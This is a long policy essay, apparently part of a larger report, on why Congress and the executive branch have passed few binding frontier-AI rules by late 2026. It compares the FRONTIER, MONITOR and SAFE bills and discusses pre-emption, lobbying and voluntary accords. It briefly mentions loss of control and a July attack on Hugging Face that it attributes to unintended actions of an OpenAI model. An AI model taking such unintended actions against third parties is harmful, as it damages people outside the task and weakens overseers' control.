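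These controls are real constraints, but they are weak evidence that governments expect AGI soon. A government would want to keep such chips from a rival's army whether it expected AGI in 2028 or never. Suppose a government that expects AGI soon has a 90 percent chance of restricting chips, and one that only considers AI militarily important has a 70 percent chance. An observer who initially thought the two equally likely should, after seeing the controls, raise the probability that the government expects AGI soon from 50 percent to only 56 percent.

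The exceptions are better evidence of what governments expect. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful chip but not its newest, to approved customers in China, with the government taking 25 percent of the proceeds. Supporters of such sales argue that China will otherwise develop its own chips sooner and stop depending on American ones. That argument makes sense if the contest lasts decades, but almost none if it might be decided in 2027 or 2028, because China would have the chips running in the years that mattered and the benefits of its dependence would come later. The decision therefore suggests that, at the end of 2025, the president either did not expect AGI within about two years or did not connect AGI with computing power. The November 2026 rule goes the other way, although rivalry with China is enough to explain it.

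Support for energy can be read in the same way. Trump wants to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050, but new reactors take many years to build, so most of that power will arrive long after the dates that the AI Futures Project and Hassabis give. Faster permits for data centers could matter sooner, though a local official with no opinion about AGI might also support a data center for the tax revenue.

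Some skeptics suspect that national security officials talk about AGI for ordinary institutional reasons. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Lindsay, 2025) argues that defense contractors and acquisition offices benefit from warning that China or Russia may win the race to superintelligence. Lindsay, who studies military technology at Georgia Tech, puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or 2041 at "approximately zero", which is hard to defend after 2026. The argument about incentives doesn't depend on that estimate, and it means that a defense official's statements about AGI warrant the same skepticism as a company's.

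AGI nevertheless appears by name in defense planning. In 2025 Jim Mitre of RAND told the Senate Armed Services Committee that AGI would pose five hard problems: wonder weapons, shifts in the balance of power, amateurs able to make weapons of mass destruction, artificial entities that act on their own, and instability. He asked senators to imagine a country that could, at the touch of a button, produce a million programmers as good as the top 1 percent of human programmers. Congress later required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI, including AGI.

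Creating a committee to plan for AGI shows that Congress takes AGI seriously as a possibility and little more, since a committee costs little and military staffs plan for many wars they do not expect to fight. The content of the planning may matter more than its existence. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who worked on AI policy, says in *DoD & AGI Preparedness* that the United States is in two races, the familiar competition with China and a race toward superintelligence itself, which he calls "alien to our strategic thinking". Chip controls and power plants can help a country win against China, but they do nothing to keep a superintelligence under control once that country has built it.

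## Why legislatures pass little and pass it late

Congress might pass very little about AI even if most of its members expected AGI soon. A committee chair, the Speaker of the House, 41 senators or the president can each stop a bill that a majority supports. By mid-September 2026, members had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the AI industry or help it grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). None of the bills setting safety rules for frontier models had become law by early December.

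### The path of the FRONTIER Act

In early June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It dealt with the workforce, education and research as well as catastrophic risk, and would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. Industry, civil society and labor groups all opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

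On July 23 Obernolte introduced a smaller bill, the FRONTIER Act, with five original cosponsors, including Trahan. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) gives its number as H.R. 9925. The sponsors had spent seven weeks collecting comments. They kept the draft's commerce provisions and narrowed its override of state laws, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. Seven weeks is quick for Congress, and an essay on the forum LessWrong was titled *Congress moves at tech pace*.

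The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes duties that grow with the size of the developer. Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on it and tell the government about serious incidents. A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. The largest companies, about five with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, must retain an "independent verification organization", a government-licensed private body that continuously assesses whether the company has its risks under control.

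The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order. Federal officials could restrict a frontier model on those grounds only through this process. Had the bill been law in June, Secretary Lutnick could probably still have stopped Anthropic's two models, but he would have had to give reasons and defend them.

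A House committee has to approve an AI bill before it reaches the floor, and a chair who dislikes the bill can leave it off the schedule. Eleven AI bills got through committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On September 16, Obernolte, Trahan and eight colleagues urged House leaders to act. Their letter mentions dozens of bipartisan bills that committees had already approved, presumably because it covers a longer period than one summer (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*).

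Committee approval does not guarantee a vote, because House leaders control floor time. Speaker Mike Johnson had little desire to use it for AI safety. In Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), he called the industry's warnings overstated and said of the companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate." He also feared that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China, but this was not a reason to keep the FRONTIER Act off the floor, because the bill contains no moratorium.

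Ending debate on most bills in the Senate takes 60 votes, and Republicans held 53 seats. Majority Leader John Thune was writing a separate bill with Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which cites a Reuters story, that bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block unsafe models. Thune told Roll Call that he would see whether it "gets any traction". His deputy, John Barrasso, did not think any version was close to a vote. So even if the FRONTIER Act had passed the House, it would have reached a Senate whose leaders preferred their own bill.

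President Trump could also veto the bill, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him. In September he called the warnings about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Two weeks later he signed the voluntary accord with the companies, so his view may be less fixed than it seems from his posts. But he has not asked Congress for binding rules on frontier safety.

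By December 4 Trahan had a revised FRONTIER Act that no longer overrides stronger state laws. Obernolte is not formally on it, though Trahan says they are still talking. Hashim and colleagues describe it as one of three serious frontier bills, all of them new or newly revised, so none had come near a floor vote. The bills expire when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, so Johnson will no longer control the House floor, but they will still need Republican votes in the Senate and either Trump's signature or enough additional Republican votes to override a veto.

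### The three bills compared

The other two bills are the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act in the Senate on December 3 (Targeted News Service carries his announcement). The SAFE AI Act, from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy, was still a discussion draft in early December. All three bills would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department.

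| | FRONTIER, July version | FRONTIER, revised | MONITOR | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests or verifies | Licensed private organizations | Private organizations | Private organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Who can block a model | Commerce secretary, by temporary order | The government | The government, whose approval every release needs | Commerce secretary |
| Limits on the pace of development | Only by emergency order | No general limits | No general limits | CAISI may require them |
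| Stronger state laws | Overridden | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Sponsors' parties | Both | Democratic | Democratic | Both |

MONITOR reaches the third rung of the ladder, licensing. SAFE does not require a license in name, but models would have to meet government safety standards, and evaluators would test them before internal use and before release. SAFE also reaches the fourth rung, because CAISI could make a company limit how fast its models' capabilities grow or the resources it puts into them, and could require a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. They call SAFE the first bill to address the pace of development directly. The Sanders bill did so earlier, but SAFE has a Republican sponsor and a much better chance of passing.

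The bills also differ in how a company would pay for a failure. SAFE would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Hugging Face could presumably have sued OpenAI under such a rule after the July attack. The July version of FRONTIER relied on fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, and up to $10 million a day for defying an emergency order. A violation lasting a month could cost $30 million, thirty times California's maximum for a violation but still small for a company with over $5 billion in revenue.

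The choice between private and government testers depends partly on which tests already exist. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues for licensing private verifiers because the necessary tests do not exist yet. Competing organizations might invent them sooner than one small agency. But a company would choose and pay its own verifier, which would give the verifier a reason to be lenient. To limit this risk, the July bill includes conflict-of-interest rules and an annual report by Congress's auditors on whether the verifiers are independent.

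### Pre-emption

Pre-emption, the overriding of state laws by a federal law, has probably done more than any other single issue to stop AI bills in Congress. Companies want one set of rules for the whole country, and for many Republicans that is the main reason to legislate at all. Many Democrats and safety groups will not give up state laws, the only binding American rules on frontier AI, in exchange for weaker federal ones. A bill therefore loses votes whether or not it includes pre-emption.

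In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. Even Amodei, who wanted federal rules, called it "too blunt" (Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the dispute). The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, and Republican leaders failed to attach a similar measure to the annual defense bill that winter. Obernolte and Trahan's draft of June 2026 cut the ten years to three (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). By December, none of the three main bills would override a stronger state law.

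The July version of FRONTIER shows why the details are contentious. It overrode state rules only on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk, and left alone laws that protect minors or govern how people use AI. But Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that campaigns for AI rules, points out in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the override would begin at once and had no end date, while the market of private assessors would take years to set up. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) supports this objection, because it gives large developers a year after enactment to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor. During that year, a company might have been free of California's rules without yet having to follow the federal ones.

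*America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, by Obernolte and Trahan in Bloomberg Government, defends a single national rule on the ground that AI's risks cross state lines. They do, but this supports a federal minimum and doesn't show that states should be barred from going further. The usual argument for a federal maximum is the cost of complying with fifty different laws, which so far looks modest. CSIS found that the same few requirements, such as a safety framework and a risk assessment, recur in state bills and foreign rules. OpenAI has even proposed a "reverse federalism" that would write state laws into federal law (Khan 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Companies that can accept the current state laws are probably more worried about future ones from California.

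If a future bill needs Republican votes, some pre-emption may return. LawAI, which publishes legal research on AI, wrote that Congress should not pass the June draft as written, but that a version with narrower pre-emption and stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step". The December bills have the stronger powers, but Obernolte's absence from the revised FRONTIER Act suggests that dropping pre-emption may have lost them Republican support. He has not publicly linked his absence to that change.

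### Divided committees and missing expertise

AI touches so many subjects that no single committee controls it. Trahan's FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department oversee it. A Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test advanced models, and a House bill from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. Each department answers to different committees, whose members gain influence if their department gets the work. Trahan also chose Commerce on principle. She told an audience in September that she wanted the work done in the open "rather than buried inside the national security apparatus".

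Sponsors can avoid some of this by writing a narrower bill, but then they have to drop provisions. The June draft protected whistleblowers, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). ARI complained that the July bill gave whistleblowers no way to report a violation. Labor committees usually handle retaliation against employees, so the most likely explanation is that the sponsors kept only the provisions that fall under the commerce committees.

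Congress also lacks technical staff. In 1995 it closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which employed around 140 people to advise members on science, and it has never fully replaced it. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Senator Schiff writes that he has spent four years learning about AI from experts and is "not sure everyone in Congress has been doing the same".

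A shortage of expertise probably affects what bills contain, but it does not explain the lack of votes very well, since members have written dozens of bills. The July version of FRONTIER leaves the minimum requirements for safety frameworks to a new under secretary of commerce, who would have 180 days to write them. Delegation is sensible when the subject changes quickly, but members who cannot judge the details have little choice but to delegate.

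The July text also appears to contain an error that a technical adviser might have caught. It lets the under secretary raise the threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it. If dangerous models come to need less computing power, as Anthropic expects, the under secretary could only ask Congress for another law to cover those below the threshold.

### Lobbying and election money

In 2025 Meta spent about $26 million lobbying the federal government on all issues, including AI, and OpenAI spent about $3 million. Election spending is larger. Leading the Future, a political committee whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favor light national rules on AI. Its first target was Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic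 gave $20 million to Public First Action, an opposing group. Hashim and colleagues expect AI spending in the 2028 election to be far higher than in the midterms.

The effect of this money is hard to measure. A member who sees the industry attack the sponsor of an AI law may decide not to sponsor one, but nobody can count the bills that members chose not to write. The Senate's near-unanimous vote against the moratorium shows that companies can lose badly in Congress. Some companies also backed FRONTIER, whose supporters include "industry stakeholders," according to Trahan's office. Money probably does more to delay bills than to decide what members believe, because opponents can block a bill just by keeping Congress from acting on it.

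Companies can also influence a law by helping to write it. One of Reuters's four sources on the Thune bill was a lobbyist involved in the talks. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and that it arguably made it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's public call in June for the government to have the power to block releases, and it partly supports the Center for AI Safety's complaint about the company's lobbying. Four days after the leak, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

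Even a company that sincerely wants regulation can slow it down by adding another draft, because each one gives undecided legislators another reason to wait and see which wins.

### Which harm to legislate about

Almost everyone in Congress agrees that something should be done about AI, but they have quite different things in mind. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's list from June, includes a bill on financial fraud, one on labels for government publications and one on chatbots that falsely claim to have a professional license. Cruz canceled a committee session on AI before the August recess to concentrate on child safety. He has said that his bill with Thune and Klobuchar concerns biological and nuclear threats, while Hawley's also covers loss of control.

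On September 16, the day Trahan and her colleagues sent their letter, the House did pass an AI-related bill, which dealt with electricity prices. It would require state regulators to consider charging data centers the full cost of the new power they need. Voters pay for electricity every month, so members who vote for the bill can point to a benefit that people will notice. This is harder for members who vote to prevent a catastrophe, because the most they can point to is that it did not happen.

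Congress could legislate about all of these harms, but floor time is scarce, particularly in an election year. A member who has already voted for one AI bill may also feel less pressure to vote for another.

### Eighteen months at the current rate of progress

Passing a law takes time, and so does putting it into effect. Under SAFE the commerce secretary could order an emergency halt almost immediately, but most of the bill's other measures would start 18 months after passage. METR's estimate from November 2026 is that the time horizon of AI models doubles every 3.6 months and has reached up to 27 hours. The number of doublings in 18 months is

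18 / 3.6 = 5,

and five doublings multiply the horizon by 2^5, or 32. It would then be 27 × 32 = 864 hours, which is more than 21 weeks of full-time work. Congress would have written the rules with one kind of AI in view, and they would take effect when models could do, half the time, a job that takes a skilled person five months.

This assumes that the bill passes at once. If Congress took a year to pass it, the total delay would be 30 months. The result depends heavily on the doubling time:

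| Doubling time | Horizon after 18 months | Horizon after 30 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 864 hours | about 8,700 hours |
| 7 months | about 160 hours | about 530 hours |
| 12 months | about 76 hours | about 150 hours |

The middle row uses the slower rate that held for several years after 2019. Even at that rate, AI would go from doing tasks that take a few days to doing tasks that take about a month before most of the law applied.

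The extrapolation could easily fail. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks with checkable answers, while long real-world jobs also involve vague instructions and other people. Epoch AI found that models with very long horizons still fell short of its own standard for staff. Progress also depends on spending, which cannot keep growing at its recent rate forever. The trend is also hard to measure, because establishing that a task takes 864 hours requires paying skilled people to do it. Having three people each do the task at $100 an hour would cost about $260,000 per task, so nobody is likely to test many. Progress could also be faster than the trend predicts if AI speeds up its own development.

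A longer time horizon also does not translate directly into danger. A model might become 32 times better on this measure without becoming much better at designing a virus. But legislators face a difficulty even if the forecast of 864 hours is wrong, as long as models in mid-2028 differ greatly from those of late 2026. Few people who follow the field would deny that they will.

SAFE's emergency power makes the delay less dangerous, but perhaps not by much. The secretary has to notice a threat before halting anything. Evaluators inside the companies would be best placed to notice one, but they would probably arrive only with the later measures. The simplest improvement would be to start the evaluators' work first and the detailed standards afterward.

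Official start dates can slip as well. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring companies that run critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks, but Khan notes that four years later the government still had not settled what counts as a reportable incident. The July version of FRONTIER requires three sets of regulations within 180 days, all of them harder to write than a definition of a cyberattack.

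### A faster legislature

California shows how much of the delay comes from Congress's own rules. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He signed SB 53 exactly a year later, and it took effect three months after that. Democrats held both houses and the governorship, and the state senate has no equivalent of the U.S. Senate's 60-vote threshold for ordinary bills. New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier AI laws, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

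California passed SB 53 quickly partly because the bill required less than the state's first attempt. A year later, Ziosi and her co-authors were still writing about the choices the state had to make to implement it. China was faster still. Its generative AI rules took effect four months after the draft, but regulators wrote them and no opposition could delay them. The European Union took more than five years to go from first proposing its AI Act to being able to fine a frontier developer. Congress has not passed anything yet, but by that standard it is not unusually slow.

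### Slowness as a safeguard

The framers of the US Constitution made lawmaking difficult on purpose. Alexander Hamilton argued in *The Federalist* that blocking some bad laws was worth the loss of a few good ones. The proposed 2025 moratorium on state AI regulation supports his argument, since the slow process that people now complain about also stopped that bill. If the House could have legislated alone, states would have been unable to regulate AI for ten years, and California's and New York's frontier AI laws would probably not exist.

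Delay has also improved the bills. In June 2026 the most serious proposal in the House would have frozen state regulation for three years. By December there were three proposals that included a power to block models and did not freeze state regulation. People who want strong rules should prefer the December bills to a law passed in June, because Congress rarely returns to a subject soon after legislating on it. Obernolte and Trahan make the related point that a law written by both parties can survive a change of government, unlike President Biden's order on AI.

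Hamilton's argument assumes that things stay roughly the same while a legislature deliberates, but companies keep training AI models in the meantime and people come to depend on them. Doing nothing therefore also has consequences that nobody voted for. How strong the case for slowness is depends on whether a bad law would do more damage than no law. Congress can try to repeal a bad law, though this is hard. If the people who fear loss of control are right, some of the damage from having no law would be permanent.

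When Congress acts slowly, it leaves strong powers to the executive. The Great American AI Act, the bill LawAI wrote about, appeared as a draft that nobody expected to pass soon. Within two weeks, Anthropic's models were off the market because of a letter from one cabinet secretary. LawAI's lawyers thought the episode showed the need for a framework that was transparent, legally sound and democratically legitimate. If a legislature takes years to agree on the limits of a power, it offers little protection against an official who is already using it.

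## Why governments prefer voluntary and reversible measures

Presidents and ministers do not need 60 votes in the Senate, yet they have mostly responded to AI with accords, task forces and orders that a successor can cancel. Jack Clark of Anthropic tried to explain this from the official's side in an essay on "eschatological" AI policy, meaning policy about the end of the world (*Import AI 410*, April 2025). He imagines a senior policymaker who thinks about a land war in Europe and inflation at breakfast, then reads a briefing about 17 groups planning attacks on the public. Then an earnest young person with a PhD tells the official that something like a god is coming in two years and that everyone will die unless the official deals with it now. Clark thinks people who believe this often do not realize how crazy they sound.

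An official who takes the visitor seriously has to learn about AI, which takes staff time away from other work, such as helping constituents with medical problems. Some experts say current AI is mostly hype, others say it matters enormously and the government should leave it alone, and others say it will probably kill everyone. Each group thinks the others started from the wrong assumptions.

Every available measure also creates problems for officials. Export controls anger a large industry and add to international tension. A new institute needs staff or money that other groups wanted. To get voluntary commitments, officials must negotiate with companies that have far more people for the talks and know far more about the technology, and critics will say that the companies captured the officials. Legislation is the hardest, because officials have to build a coalition, fight off attacks from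 both sides and answer for the consequences for years. On Clark's account, voluntary commitments are the easiest way for officials to change what companies do, though he does not say that officials should therefore prefer them.

If all the steps work, the official has averted a catastrophe that most people had never heard of and that only a minority of those who had heard of it expected. The visitor then says that these steps were the minimum needed to allow time to work on the hard problems.

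Some of this is now out of date, because the size of the predictions evidently no longer puts a president off, although the claim of danger still does. In September 2026 Trump said that AI would be bigger than the industrial revolution and that its developers "have to self-police" (Kinnard, 2026, *'We can't stifle it'*). Vice President Vance said the same day that AI would not become Skynet, the system that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films.

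Clark was right that advocates would ask for more. When Trump signed his June order, Senator Hawley supported it and immediately said he would go further (Roll Call, *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*, 2026). Amodei signed the September accord and told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). Neither man was being inconsistent, since neither had ever said a voluntary measure would be enough. But an official who hoped a concession would end the argument would be disappointed.

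### Whether voters reward prevention

Political scientists have tested Clark's point about invisible success using data on storms and floods. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) asked whether American voters reward a president's party for spending on disasters. They combined county results from the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending records and a database of disaster damage. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control.

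In simplified form, they estimated the equation

V = a × relief + b × preparedness + c × damage + d × previous vote + county effect + year effect,

where V is the percentage of a county's vote that went to the president's party. The spending and damage terms are logarithms of one plus the dollars per resident over the three years before the election. The county effect removes whatever stays constant about a place, such as a coast that hurricanes often hit, and the year effect removes national swings. The equation therefore compares each county with itself, and shows whether the president's party did better there after spending more than usual.

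Relief won votes. The estimate of *a* was 0.454, so raising relief from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about

0.454 × ln(11/2) ≈ 0.77 percentage points.

At that rate, an extra vote cost about $27,000. The estimated effect of preparedness spending on votes was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The same was true for projects that a president started and finished within one term, which suggests that successors taking the credit is not the only reason. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of about $3 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

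Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that preparedness spending saved far more than it cost. A 1 percent increase in spending over two election cycles, about $6.7 million, reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105 percent, or $49.4 million. Each dollar therefore saved about $7.37 in one cycle. Allowing for interest and wear, they valued all future savings at about $15 per dollar. Their standard error is compatible with a one-cycle saving anywhere between roughly $1.60 and $13. They also point out that $7.37 is an average, and that the next dollar will probably save less if the government has already paid for the most urgent projects.

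*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) disputes the conclusion that voters care only about relief. In its national surveys, large majorities wanted more spending on prevention even if it meant higher taxes or cuts elsewhere, and voters said they would reward a candidate more for prevention than for relief. Ballot measures on disaster prevention also pass as often as other measures. Healy and Malhotra observed only election results, and voters cannot reward prevention work they have not heard about. The paper also cites research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than prevention.

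Both findings can be true if voters value prevention but rarely notice it. That would support Clark's argument. It may also help explain the appeal of accords, since a White House lunch with Elon Musk and Dario Amodei makes the news and an evaluator quietly finding a dangerous flaw in a model does not. Prevention can win support when people see it, and Healy and Malhotra mention airport security after September 11 as an example.

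The $15 estimate is not evidence about the value of preparing for AI. Floods happen often enough for researchers to compare damage with and without preparation, but there is no such record for AI catastrophes. The finding about votes applies better to AI, but mainly to budgets. It helps explain why a president might neglect CAISI, which costs money and produces nothing that most voters see, but not why a president would make testing voluntary, since a mandatory test is no less visible than a voluntary one.

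### What a president can order alone

Part of the reason is legal. An executive order is an instruction to federal agencies, and it can bind a company only where the Constitution or an act of Congress gives the president that power. In 1952 President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled, 6 to 3, that Truman had no authority to do so.

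President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president gather information about industries important to national defense. Biden used it to make developers report training runs above 10^26 operations and the results of their safety tests. The order did not let him block the release of a model, and the Act's power to gather information would have been a poor legal basis for doing so.

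Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, so an agency that stretches an old statute to cover AI is more likely to lose in court. Commerce Secretary Lutnick took that risk with his June letter to Anthropic. A voluntary framework carries much less risk, because a company that has agreed to a review has little to sue over.

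Presidents can still give companies more reason to comply with existing law without a new statute. On December 3 the Department of Justice (2026) issued guidance that prosecutors will use to judge compliance programs at companies that develop, deploy or use AI. Prosecutors consider these programs when they decide whether to charge a company and what penalty to seek, so the guidance gives companies a reason to improve their controls. But prosecutors apply it only when they suspect a crime, and a later attorney general can rewrite it.

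These limits do not explain why Trump has not asked Congress for more power, but the negotiations over his June order suggest that he did not want it. Officials had already settled on a voluntary review, and the dispute was about its length. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, some in the industry wanted to cut the review from 90 days in the May draft to 14. The final order set it at 30. NOTUS reported that the White House withdrew the May draft after David Sacks, by then the president's former AI adviser, raised concerns about its effect on the industry. Companies probably expected pressure to comply, since they would have had little reason to fight over the length of a review they felt free to ignore.

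The American separation of powers cannot fully explain the preference for voluntary measures, because the British government also chose them despite facing far weaker legal obstacles. Labour has a large majority and can usually pass its bills, but it relied on voluntary testing instead of the binding rules it had promised. The *Guardian* reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed an AI bill partly to stay in line with the Trump administration.

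### How Biden's order ended

Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it, in a document that also canceled dozens of Biden's other orders and memoranda. He needed no vote or hearing and did not have to show that the order had failed. Three days later, he told agencies to review what they had done under it and to suspend or change anything that stood in the way of American dominance in AI.

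The duty to report training runs and test results lost its legal basis. The Commerce Department had proposed a regulation in September 2024 to require such reports regularly, but had not finalized it when Biden left office. A final regulation would have been harder to remove, since an agency usually has to propose a repeal, take comments and give reasons that a court can review.

The AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up alongside the order, outlasted it. By January 2025 the institute had a staff and testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left the next month, and in June the department renamed it CAISI. An organization with employees and willing partners proved more durable than a legal duty created by executive order, which gives some support to people who want governments to build capacity first.

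Trump's June 2026 order partly restored the practice of showing powerful models to the government before release, but made it voluntary and limited it to hacking. The White House still opened the order by praising "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" that Biden had placed on developers. For more than 16 months before the order, the federal government had no general rule requiring companies to report what their most capable models could do.

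Collingridge argued that reversibility is valuable when a government is unsure of its policy, because the government can correct its mistakes. But Trump revoked the order after an election, not in response to evidence about whether the reports were useful. A government learns little from that kind of reversal. The prospect of it also weakens a measure while it is in force, since a company that expects the next president to revoke an order has less reason to spend money on complying with it.

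### Staff, information and China

Governments need people who understand frontier models to write binding rules, and most of those people work for AI companies. The Trump administration launched the Tech Force in December 2025 to recruit technical staff, but it had hired only ten employees by June, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The executive order signed that month gave the government's personnel office 60 days to expand the program's hiring of cybersecurity specialists. Pay makes recruitment harder, because the scale that covers most white-collar federal employees stops just short of $200,000 a year, and leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times as much.

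A government without its own experts depends on companies to give it early access to models and explain what those models can do. Officials may reasonably fear that a hostile company would share less. But a government can require companies to share information, as Biden did and California does. Dependence on companies is therefore a good reason to go slowly on detailed technical standards, but not to keep reporting voluntary.

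Government officials also change often. The political scientist Hugh Heclo found in *A Government of Strangers* (1977) that about half of top political appointees stayed in their jobs for less than two years. In that time, an appointee can organize an accord and see it signed, but a regulation may not take effect until someone else holds the job. Turnover can also change policy, as the contrast between Sacks and Bessent suggests.

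Fear of China also leads officials to prefer voluntary and reversible measures. Trump introduced his AI Action Plan in July 2025 by promising "to do whatever it takes to lead the world in artificial intelligence", according to CIO Dive. He withdrew the May 2026 draft, saying he thought it "could have been a blocker" to the American lead, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

Concern about delay is a better argument for short reviews than for voluntary ones. A 30-day review delays a model by 30 days whether the law requires it or the company agrees to it. Making the review voluntary saves time only for companies that refuse, and those may be the ones the government most wants to examine. An official might still prefer a voluntary review out of a reasonable fear that an agency with legal powers would gradually extend them. But Congress could limit those powers by statute, as the July version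 of the FRONTIER Act would have done.

### The defense of voluntary measures

Vance gave the fullest public defense of the administration's approach after the accord was signed on September 29. He wanted to start with competition and existing product liability law, which lets people sue a company whose product injures them. "Let's actually try what has worked in the past," he said in IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026), and then "build it out from there" if it fails. He accepted that rules can make people safer, but only if officials write them carefully, and he warned that a large new regulatory system might make the problem worse.

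Vance also distrusted the companies' motives. Two weeks earlier, he had asked why leading AI companies wanted the government to regulate them, according to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation* (2026). After the accord, he said developers should take responsibility for their products instead of asking the government for rules. His argument has some merit, because a company that has satisfied a regulator may find it easier to avoid blame when its product causes harm. But a company worried about a careless competitor cannot stop that carelessness by acting responsibly itself.

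The administration also argues for cooperation. Officials contrasted Biden's "top-down" approach with their own work "hand-in-hand with American industry", according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. Engineers who see a review as a joint effort may volunteer problems that nobody asked about, whereas a company facing a fine will have its lawyers read every answer. Aviation accident reporting works partly for this reason. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots, who receive some protection from penalties for unintentional violations. But those pilots also work under binding safety rules, so the example supports adding voluntary reporting to regulation, not replacing regulation with it.

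Voluntary measures are also quick to adopt and easy to change. The White House reached its accord about two months after the attack on Hugging Face. The signatories left room for later legislation, writing, "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (quoted in Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

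Several companies began publishing safety frameworks voluntarily in 2023 and 2024, and California's SB 53 made such frameworks compulsory for large developers in 2026. Legislators could therefore see what a framework looked like before they required one. This is the best argument for voluntary measures, but it holds only if legislatures eventually act.

Vance's reliance on liability has a more serious weakness. Lawsuits work less well when many models and users contributed to the harm, and a company cannot pay for damage far greater than its own value. Trying existing law first is therefore sensible for ordinary injuries but not for a catastrophe.

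### Whether companies kept earlier promises

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Nine more companies joined over the following year. Among other things, they promised to let outsiders test their models for dangers, protect unreleased model weights and report publicly on what their models could do. The seven intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, but more than three years later Congress has not enacted any.

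Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They wrote a detailed rubric for each promise and gave credit only for what companies had made public. The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

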